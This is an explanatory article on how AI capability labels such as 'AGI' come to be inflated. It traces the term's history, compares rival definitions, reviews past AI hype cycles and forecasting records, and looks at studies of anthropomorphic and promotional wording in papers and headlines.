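# Inflated AI capability labels and their effect on forecasts and policy

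## What is an inflated capability label?

A capability label is a short name or phrase that describes what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Examples include "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "superintelligence", "reasoning model", "agent" and looser phrases such as "expert-level". Researchers use these labels in paper titles, and companies use them to launch products. Forecasters and officials then use them to describe what they are preparing for. A label is inflated when it leads people to infer more ability than the tests behind it support.

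A capability label is a word applied to an AI system, and its definition is the rule for when the word applies. The test is the task somebody gave the system, along with the conditions and the score. The inference is what the audience comes to believe about the system. A label is inflated when the inference goes beyond what the test showed. This can happen even when the definition is clear, because most of the audience never reads it. A label without a definition is not always inflated, since people who know the test may draw only a modest conclusion.

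### A worked example

Suppose a company gives a language model (a program that produces text) an exam of 1,000 short medical questions, and the model answers 900 correctly. Practising doctors average 850 on the same exam. The company announces an "expert-level" model, and a footnote defines the phrase as matching the average doctor on this exam. The announcement is accurate, but a hospital manager reads the headline and assumes that the model could do a doctor's job.

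Suppose that a doctor spends 20% of their working time on self-contained questions with one right answer, and the rest examining patients, noticing what they have left out and following cases for months. At 90% accuracy, the model has shown success on 0.9 × 20% = 18% of the job and failure on 2%, and nobody has tested the other 80%. Even within the tested 20%, if a case needs ten such answers in a row and errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A manager who takes "90%" to mean that the model would handle nine in ten patients correctly is badly mistaken.

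The model might still do well at the untested 80%. A label is inflated when it claims more than the evidence supports, so an inflated label can later turn out to be true.

The manager's mistake is natural because exams work reasonably well for people, whose abilities tend to occur together. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, points out in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that a machine with a given score on a human exam may not be able to do what a person with that score could do.

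### Where "AGI" came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud used it to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. The paper warns about arms races and describes how automated weapons production could push evenly matched rivals to rearm before the other side did.

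The people who popularized the term did not know of that paper. According to *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (Goertzel, 2011), the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 under the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) shares the credit among Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss. Most of the field was then building narrow systems, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, and the people who popularized the term wanted a name for the older aim of a machine that thinks across many domains.

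Goertzel conceded in the 2011 post that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody is fully clear on what "intelligence" means. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term "AGI" was "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone outside the AGI camp was working on something frivolous.

The meaning of "AGI" then changed in two ways. One change made the standard easier to meet, because definitions dropped physical skill. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky had predicted machines that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and by Mitchell's account the common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, then to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Meanwhile, many speakers began using the term for a higher level of ability. In Musser's article *AI labs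 are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complains that people who say "AGI" now often mean superintelligence. Musser points out that breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were broad but barely articulate.

A single company's definition can also change. The Charter that OpenAI published in 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes it as systems "generally smarter than humans", which leaves out both autonomy and economically valuable work. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) uses the abbreviation twice without defining it. heise online noted this change of emphasis in its headline, *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

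### One system, several verdicts

Rival definitions of AGI matter mainly if they give different answers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests whether they do. It groups definitions by what each counts as an achievement, then checks against each group the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The groups include the OpenAI Charter's definition and the one in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025), which is based on a standard psychological theory of human mental abilities. They also include a definition from the AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

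| Definition | What it counts | Verdict on the systems of 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Popular usage: better than people at many cognitive tasks | Scores on chosen tasks | AGI |
| OpenAI Charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Paid work done | Undecided without evidence of machines replacing workers |
| *A Definition of AGI*: matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | A profile of mental abilities | Not AGI; storage of long-term memories was very weak |
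| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills | Learning on unfamiliar problems | Not AGI |

Aguilera Briones picked the definitions and scored them alone, and the popular-usage row is a reconstruction of how people talk, not one author's definition. The evidence is also dated. The best competition entry of 2025 solved 24% of the private set of ARC-AGI puzzles, which are based on Chollet's approach. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports much higher scores on ARC-AGI-3, a later and interactive version, for GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model whose launch in September 2026 prompted a new round of AGI claims. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software around a model in a test) and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The last row of the table therefore now looks much closer to a pass.

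Different measures still give conflicting results, though. The same model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, cautions that even a perfect score on them would not prove that a system is AGI.

### Four neighbouring labels

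"Proto-AGI" is an informal name for a system said to be an early or incomplete form of AGI. It has no agreed test, and writers have associated early AGI with both poor and strong performance. Voss and Jovanović expected "proto-AGIs" to do very poorly on existing benchmarks and professional exams, which in their view reward narrow skill. In the same year, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts, Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 because it did well on novel tasks in fields from mathematics to law.

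"Superintelligence" (ASI) means AI that far exceeds human ability in most or all fields. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper quoted by Gizmodo, he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines.

A "reasoning model" is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. An "agent" is a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with limited human direction. Both terms describe how developers built or connected a system, not how often it succeeds. An audience that hears "it can reason" or "it can act for me" is assuming a success rate.

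### Overclaiming, ambiguity and shifting meaning

Overclaiming is the simplest way for a label to mislead. It happens when results do not meet the definition that someone has stated or plainly implied. In the medical example, the company would have overclaimed if its model had scored 800 against the doctors' 850 and the announcement had still said "expert-level". The company could fix that with better results or a retraction.

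An ambiguous label can inflate a capability without stating anything false. "Better than a human" leaves open which humans, at which tasks, and with how much access and effort, and Aguilera Briones argues that these unstated choices largely determine the answer. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and calls "human-level" a sociological comparison, on the grounds that there is no standard human, no standard list of tasks and no fixed budget of time or tools. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society pointed out that neither named a definition or a test. Nobody could show such a statement to be false, and each listener could choose a preferred meaning, so a claim like this should name the definition it uses.

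A word's meaning can shift between the time the audience learned it and the time a speaker uses it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026) that AGI once meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that some recent writers equate it with benchmark scores or with a share of paid work. The history above partly supports them, but it also shows the meaning shifting upward, toward superintelligence, which their account leaves out. Readers can guard against shifts in either direction by checking whose definition is being used and what year it dates from.

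### Discounted achievements

A label can also understate what a model can do. The hospital manager, having been disappointed once, now calls the model "a quiz machine". If a later trial shows it handling 60% of real cases to a doctor's standard and the manager still expects nothing from it, the manager is inferring less than the test supports.

People have made this error about AI for decades. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine meets the definition, and downgrade the skill it mastered to something mechanical. This happened with chess and later with Go.

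The researchers Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks think the same habit now keeps people from recognizing AGI. In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, excerpted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that by reasonable standards generally intelligent machines already exist. They hold machines to the standards people apply to one another. Johnson, writing for the University of California, San Diego, describes three levels of evidence: ordinary literacy and conversation, then expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, then revolutionary discoveries. The researchers hold that the best language models already meet the first two. They see no reason to require the third of a machine, since few humans reach it.

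Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote their essay in reply. They object that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and the birds could do it with pictures they had never seen, yet nobody credits pigeons with flexible abstract thought. The argument is a fair warning against inferring a whole mind from a test score. The essay's treatment of mathematics may not hold up as well. It plays down AI proofs of isolated open problems as fast recombination of known techniques. In September 2026 the AGI Society reported that OpenAI had disclosed a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous questions in mathematics. By OpenAI's account, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified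 it, so crediting Astra with generating the proof would inflate its capabilities. Independent scrutiny was still to come. If the proof holds up, calling it mere recombination would look like the habit that Hofstadter described.

### Is the word worth keeping?

Some critics would drop the term "AGI" altogether. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call it "a vague signifier" whose definitions mostly suit those trying to build it, and they point to a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that treating AGI as always about to arrive keeps investment flowing and overrides other concerns, such as the climate damage from data centres. An earlier AI Now report, quoted in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), dismissed AGI as "purely a marketing term". *Pathways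 to AGI* (2026) adds that many definitions come from companies that sell models, so features of their current products end up in the definitions.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that the concept of artificial general intelligence is flawed whoever uses it. They say a field's goal must be feasible, consistent and assessable. Literal generality is not feasible, because finite resources spread over unlimited tasks leave almost nothing for each. Human abilities are not really general either, since even Magnus Carlsen, one of the greatest chess players, is poor at chess by the standard of computers. The definition in OpenAI's Charter is not assessable, because the list of valuable tasks keeps growing. They would aim instead for systems that can learn to outperform humans at anything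 important that humans do, and can also do tasks that humans can't. This goal emphasizes the speed of learning, which is easier to measure, but "important" is no better defined than "general".

The case for keeping the word is that it has been useful as a goal. It gave scattered researchers a common aim when, as Goertzel recalls to Musser, people who talked about building thinking machines were seen as nutcases. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* entry still states that aim clearly, as competence that transfers across tasks without retraining for each one. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the word is vague, but in *A Definition of AGI* they argue for a concrete definition, because the lack of one hides how far specialised systems are from human cognition. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a misnamed goal misdirects the field, and cite definitions that reduce AI to imitating people.

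The two camps are largely talking about different uses of the term "AGI". Aguilera Briones observes that a term used to coordinate research can be vaguer than one used to issue verdicts, and that a commercial interest behind a definition weakens its standing as a public standard without making it false. The marketing critique is strongest against announcements that AGI has arrived or is about to, and the defence is strongest when a laboratory is describing what it hopes to build. A laboratory can say it is working toward AGI with only a loose definition, but a claim to have built AGI needs a named definition and a test that the system could have failed.

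## What do earlier AI hype cycles show?

Researchers were announcing thinking machines decades before anyone used the term "AGI". Many histories of the field blame such announcements for two "AI winters", slumps in funding and interest in the 1970s and the late 1980s. The three best-known episodes began with claims that went well beyond the evidence, but what happened to funding afterwards is more complicated than those histories suggest.

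### The perceptron, 1958

The perceptron was a design for a machine that learns to sort images by strengthening the simple units that respond to them. Its inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, introduced it in a Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory bulletin. Rosenblatt (1958) promised a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control".

Rosenblatt calculated how well a perceptron with 100 units in each of two competing groups would tell squares from circles. After seeing 100 of each, it would correctly classify a shape it had seen before with probability 0.92 and a new one with probability 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing. An experimenter had to force the right response to each training shape, so these figures depended on human training, which the opening promise had ruled out. Without that intervention, an early version gradually came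 to give the same answer to everything. Rosenblatt reported that simulations on an IBM 704 computer confirmed the theory. In one trial, according to a Cornell writer quoted by Visionary Marketing (2024), the computer learned after 50 attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

The New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. Another Times headline called the device the "embryo" of a computer that would read and grow wiser. The word "embryo", like "proto-AGI" today, leads readers to judge a system by what it might become. Rosenblatt, the device's inventor, also inflated the story. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes his claim that factories could one day build conscious brains that reproduced themselves.

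The US Navy started funding Rosenblatt's project in July 1957, a year before the headlines, so press coverage can't explain the first funding. Researchers who preferred programs built from explicit logical rules later took over the field. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes a 1983 textbook that dismissed learning from random networks in two sentences. Rosenblatt's claims went far beyond the evidence available in 1958, but the people who dismissed his method were also wrong, since networks of simulated neurons returned in the 2010s as deep learning.

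### The years before the Lighthill report

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to take over every human function in organizations in "much less than 25 years". He and Allen Newell had already built a celebrated program that proved theorems. The most admired demonstration of the following decade was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd described in a 1971 thesis. It answered typed questions about a simulated table of blocks, such as whether anything was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than its own support. Winograd later said that SHRDLU's famous dialogue was carefully scripted and that the program was never reliable, even about blocks.

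Such programs searched through possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10²⁰ possible twenty-step plans. Success in a tiny world was therefore weak evidence that a program would succeed in a larger one.

American funding for machine translation collapsed after ALPAC, a government-sponsored panel, issued a damning report in 1966. In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI as a whole, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill supported industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed funding the ambitious work meant to join the two into a general science of machine intelligence.

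Historians dispute much of the usual account, in which exaggerated promises led to disappointment, Lighthill exposed the failure, and funders on both sides of the Atlantic pulled out. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, shows that the Council steered the apparently independent review from the start, and that Lighthill had always believed the best research was tied to practical problems. Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, saying that the Council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. In the United States, a 1973 law barred the military's research agency, ARPA, from funding work without a direct military use. Congress was worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam War, so ARPA would have had to cut back on basic AI research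 even if the results had been excellent.

Haigh doubts that AI went through a general winter in the 1970s. Membership of the main American special interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, while its parent society grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Membership measures interest rather than grants, and Haigh accepts that the few elite laboratories that relied on ARPA may have suffered. Researchers at those laboratories were also the most likely to write memoirs, which may be why histories describe a slump across the whole field.

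### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from a human specialist. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote candidate rules, ran them on test cases and traced each mistake to the rule that caused it. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading promoter of expert systems, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

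The expert systems boom had a commercial success behind it. The computer maker DEC used a system called XCON to turn customers' orders into manufacturing plans, and said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But configuring computers is a narrow task with checkable answers, while investors were paying for the automation of expertise in general.

Fear of Japanese competition brought public money into AI. The Japanese government had launched the Fifth Generation project, whose aims included computers that people could use with ordinary language. Feigenbaum successfully campaigned to present the project as a major economic threat to the United States. In 1983 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised Congress military applications such as self-driving vehicles. Britain and Europe also started programmes.

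At a conference in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which autonomous vehicles failed to drive, the Japanese project led nowhere, every startup failed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the word "AI". Much of that happened. DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies that had bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems.

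Haigh calls this the real AI winter and does blame hype for it, but hype was not the only cause, since US budget cuts contributed and South Korean funding for AI kept rising through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, also began as a bold idea that some doubted was practical, and university-linked startups sold them too, yet that industry produced Oracle. Most customers for expert systems could not build the skills to use them, which explains the different outcomes better than the boldness of the original promises.

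### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

Case histories depend on which cases historians pick. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) worked more systematically, searching more than three million New York Times articles published from January 1986 to mid-2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI and paid three people to rate each one for relevance, optimism or pessimism, and particular hopes and concerns.

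The share of articles that discussed AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Their tone changed much less, with optimistic articles outnumbering pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the whole period. On this evidence, newspapers responded to the AI winter mainly by covering AI less. Complaints that AI was progressing too slowly peaked in 1988, after the expert-systems market had begun to fail, so readers who waited for sceptical coverage would have been warned late.

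The method has some weak points. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern as present if at least one of the three raters marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, it was right about 81% of the time. The study also covers only one newspaper, and its full-text data start too late to show the build-up to the 1980s boom.

### The record of past predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, drawn from a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, and reduced each to a single year. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) named a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar distribution. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from lay predictions and from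 past failures.

The comparison with laypeople, which people still repeat, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet column behind it recorded how someone had reached a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

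| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but their predictions no longer look alike. People who called their work AGI research expected AGI soonest. They may have known more, or optimists may have been more likely to join the field. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guessed that this kind of selection makes the median prediction about two decades earlier, and that relying on voluntary public statements instead of surveys shifts it by less than one decade.

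The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw in that it leaves out cautious forecasts. A prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date within 42 years. The wide disagreement among predictors is stronger evidence. Their predictions often differed by fifty years, so most must be wrong by decades. A follow-up study, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014), again found experts overconfident. It also found that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

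### The Gartner curve

The consultancy Gartner popularised the "hype cycle" as a description of these ups and downs. A new technology triggers interest, and expectations rise to an inflated peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then climb more gently to a plateau of productive use. A panel chaired by Brooks says in *AI Perception vs. Reality* that AI's hype trends have followed this pattern, but it offers no measurements for this. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* cites hype research that calls the curve a folk theory, and a 2016 review by Dedehayir and Steinert that criticised it as inaccurate and simplistic.

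AI's history fits the hype cycle curve badly. In Fast and Horvitz's newspaper data, the low point came in 1995. In the counts of printed words that Haigh uses, mentions of AI were still falling in 2010, at less than a third of their peak. Two reasonable measures of interest therefore place the trough at least fifteen years apart. The expert systems industry never reached a plateau. Neural networks went out of fashion for decades and then came back far stronger than before.

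People in the middle of a boom could not use a hype curve to work out where they stood, even if it had fitted every past technology. Suppose that an index of enthusiasm reads 10, 20, 40, 80 and 70 in five successive years. An analyst looking back will call 80 the peak if the next two readings are 40 and 15, but will call the dip to 70 a pause if they are 150 and 300. In the fifth year, nobody could tell from the index alone which would follow. Gartner estimated in November 2024 that generative AI had just passed its peak of hype. Checking that estimate at the time required other information, such as what the systems could do and who was paying for them.

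McDermott based his 1984 warning on that kind of information. Startups were multiplying, companies were hiring anyone with a few months' experience in AI, and the government's plans depended on unproven methods working at scale. Even so, he called the disaster scenario unlikely.

### How the boom of 2026 compares

Like the earlier booms, today's AI financing depends on success that has not yet arrived. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes the funding of AI investment as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says this makes stress in one market more likely to spread to others. It also says that uncertainty about how much the investment will earn has made asset prices more volatile. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expects the large technology companies to issue more than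 $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies. Reuters reported that the Bank believes share prices depend on AI delivering the expected profits.

The current boom has produced technical results unlike any from the earlier ones. In October 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It also released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the second proof in November but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

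Winograd chose SHRDLU's world and scripted its conversation. OpenAI could not have scripted these results, because mathematicians had posed the problems long before without knowing the answers, and proof-checking software verifies every step. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict. A proof arrived in November 2026 with the help of AI. Their point that insights are unpredictable still stands, but insights can come sooner than expected as well as later.

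These proofs don't show that lenders will get their money back, since XCON also worked and the market around it still collapsed. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* argues that the current boom is sounder than the dot-com bubble because the leading companies have substantial revenue, citing more than $10 billion of AI revenue at Microsoft in 2024. But it also puts OpenAI's value at about 46 times its revenue, compared with 12 times for software companies generally, which makes sense only if investors expect rapid growth. A system can do everything its developers say and still earn less than its lenders need, so a financial crash would be weak evidence that the claims about capability were false.

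### What false alarms justify

If researchers in every decade predict human-level machines within about twenty years, they would make that prediction whether or not the machines were close. Hearing it again should then barely change a listener's mind. That is a good reason to ignore the prediction, but it is not evidence that human-level machines are far away.

Past failures can still supply a starting probability. For illustration, suppose that after three failed booms, someone gives the next claim of imminent human-level AI a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. They then see new results that they judge six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is another false alarm. The odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. Someone with the same starting odds who judges the results only one and a half times as likely ends at 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. Two people can therefore agree about the history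 and still disagree about the present because they read the new evidence differently.

The starting probability also depends on which past cases one counts. The perceptron, the early search programs and expert systems are famous partly because they disappointed. Haigh points out that researchers of the same era also made overly optimistic predictions about computer graphics, databases and communication by computer, and that the technology eventually surpassed those predictions. Someone who counts only AI booms will start out more sceptical than someone who counts ambitious promises about computers in general, and one cannot tell from the historical record which comparison is right.

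## How do labels travel from papers and launches to the press?

Most people encounter AI capability labels in headlines, after a researcher or executive has chosen the word and a journalist has repeated or changed it. Researchers have used software to study the wording of large collections of abstracts and headlines, and found that papers increasingly describe AI in human terms and use promotional language. These counts cannot distinguish true claims from false ones, so it also helps to trace particular labels from their source to the news.

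### Scoring human-like language

Anthropomorphic language attributes human traits or abilities to a machine. *ANTHROSCORE* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) measures it using pronouns, because English writers refer to a person as "he" or "she" and to a thing as "it". If "she" would fit naturally in place of a piece of software's name, the rest of the sentence describes the software much as it would describe a person.

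The calculation has three steps:

1. Take a sentence that mentions the system and replace the system's name with a blank.
2. Use a masked language model, a program trained to guess missing words, to estimate how likely each word is to fill the blank. Add up the probabilities of the human pronouns, then add up those of the non-human pronouns.
3. Divide the human total by the non-human total and take the natural logarithm.

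The score of a sentence is A = ln(P_human ÷ P_non-human). A score of 0 means that human and non-human pronouns are equally likely. A score of 1 means that human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely, and a negative score means that non-human pronouns such as "it" are more likely. The score of a longer text is the average over its sentences.

With the name removed, the sentence "The system must decide whether to admit the job", simplified from a real abstract in the study, becomes "____ must decide whether to admit the job". Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to "he", 0.06 to "she" and 0.09 to "it". The human pronouns are then 0.36 ÷ 0.09 = 4 times as likely as "it", and the score is ln 4, or about 1.4. If the next sentence is "We tested the system on 500 jobs", the model might assign 0.02 to human pronouns and 0.40 to "it", for a score of ln 0.05, or about −3.0. The two sentences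 average −0.8. Because the system's name is removed, the score depends entirely on the words around it.

To check the method, two of the researchers read 400 sentences without seeing the scores and marked any that suggested human feelings, behaviour or thought. The marked sentences were significantly more likely to score above average. Outside raters would have made this a stronger check.

A random sample of sentences averaged −3.28, so "it" was about 27 times as likely as a human pronoun. Most technical writing therefore treats software as a thing. A rise in the average usually means that this tendency has weakened slightly, since the average abstract is still far from describing software as a person.

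### Papers and headlines

Cheng and colleagues applied AnthroScore to 601,964 computer science and statistics abstracts, dated May 2007 to September 2023, from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. They added 55,185 abstracts from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a society for research on language processing by computer, and 13,719 headlines, with opening lines, from news articles that cited the arXiv papers. They then looked for eight common words for technical objects, such as "system", "model" and "algorithm".

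Average scores rose over time in both sets of papers. The rank correlation between year and score, where 1 would mean a rise every year, was 0.54 for the arXiv abstracts and 0.63 for the ACL abstracts. Papers about language models scored higher than other papers. Among the ten largest arXiv categories, wording became more human-like only in machine learning, so part of the overall rise came from the growing number of machine-learning papers rather than from a change in how people write.

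Headlines scored higher than abstracts in all ten of those categories. The gap remained when the researchers compared the headlines only with the papers they cited, so a preference among journalists for unusually human-like papers can't explain it. The verbs that distinguished high-scoring news sentences were "say", "hire", "beat", "encounter" and "fool". Some of the gap may come from general headline-writing habits, because headline writers like a subject that does something, whatever the topic. The study had no comparison group of headlines about topics other than AI.

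The researchers found no significant rise over time in the headlines. This is weak evidence that headlines stayed the same, because news articles supplied only about 3,000 of the roughly one million mentions in the study, and a modest trend could easily have gone undetected. Still, the result doesn't fit the idea that the press has grown steadily more excitable. The researchers did measure a change in the papers, but the headlines started from a higher level.

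In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences scored above 0. By that rule, the share of anthropomorphic ACL abstracts rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Between January 2023 and December 2024, the share rose from 34% to 40% in computer science papers on arXiv, and from just over 40% to 48% in papers that mention large language models.

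The jump from 11% to 34% between the two collections is hard to explain, since the earlier study had found ACL papers to be more human-like than most. The change within each collection is more trustworthy than the level. Longer abstracts are more likely to qualify under the yes-or-no rule because they have more chances to include one such sentence. If each relevant sentence had a 2% chance of scoring above 0, an abstract with three of them would qualify about 6% of the time and one with six about 11% of the time, even if nobody's writing style changed. Length can't fully explain the increase, though, because the average score per sentence also went up, and that doesn't depend on length.

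### Promotional words

Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025) report in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* that abstracts have been getting longer. They analysed 17 million journal articles published between 2000 and 2024 and measured how often the abstracts used any of 139 promotional terms, such as "novel", "outstanding" and "unique". They divided each count by the abstract's length, so longer abstracts don't score higher just for having more words, as they can under the yes-or-no rule.

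Promotional terms became more common in all 23 fields, including mathematics, which uses relatively few of them. Business papers used the most for much of the period, but computer science papers have since overtaken them. The increase is therefore not limited to AI. The researchers suggest competition for reviewers' attention as a cause, and that competition affects every field.

The rise accelerated after 2023, when researchers began using chatbots to help them write. Cunningham and colleagues identified 300 words, such as "delve" and "intricacies", that are much more common in machine-written abstracts than in human ones. In the four scientific fields they examined, the quarter of papers with the most of these words had promotional scores about 30% higher than the quarter with the fewest. Their list includes "groundbreaking", which is itself promotional, so some of the correlation may come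 from similar vocabulary in this list and the list of promotional words. Even so, language models may now be adding some of the promotional language in papers about language models.

The list of promotional terms also includes "significant", "effective", "first" and "robust", so a medical researcher who reports a statistically significant result adds to the count without promoting anything. Comparing scores over time is more useful than any single score, provided that neutral uses of these words have not become more common too.

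### What the counts miss

Some of Cheng and colleagues' examples show that human-like wording and false claims about ability are different things. One news sentence warned that large language models "don't actually think" and sometimes make things up. It scored high for human-like wording because people also make things up. Another sentence praised DeepMind for pioneering AI models that could mimic human cognition. It made a sweeping claim about the models' ability but scored low because it treated them as something DeepMind makes. A third example, about an AI system that defeated human players, scored high and may have been true.

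The measures also don't capture the labels that matter most to forecasters and officials. AnthroScore can't score "Welcome to the AGI era" because the phrase contains no system name to replace with a blank, and "AGI" is not among the promotional adjectives. The researchers compare abstracts with headlines, but they don't follow a single claim from an abstract through a press release to a headline to see who added what. Finding out whether such wording makes readers believe more would require experiments on people.

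### "Sparks of AGI"

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, posted a paper about the model titled *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues had asked an early version of GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams, write a mathematical proof in rhyme, and solve problems in coding, medicine and law. They concluded that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system.

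That sentence contains at least three qualifications, and the paper has more. Bubeck and colleagues said they did not mean that GPT-4 came close to doing everything a person can do. They called their approach "somewhat subjective and informal". They borrowed a definition of intelligence that a group of psychologists endorsed in 1994, which includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. They conceded that GPT-4's planning was doubtful, and that the model arguably could not learn from experience at all, since it did not change after training.

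Bubeck and colleagues set no score that GPT-4 had to reach to count as an early AGI, so no result could have counted against the label. They had good reason to avoid standard benchmarks, because GPT-4 might have seen the questions and answers during training. But they replaced the benchmarks largely with examples they chose themselves, and they used a version of the model that outsiders could not use. Readers could see that GPT-4 had done some surprising things but had little way to judge how often it would do them.

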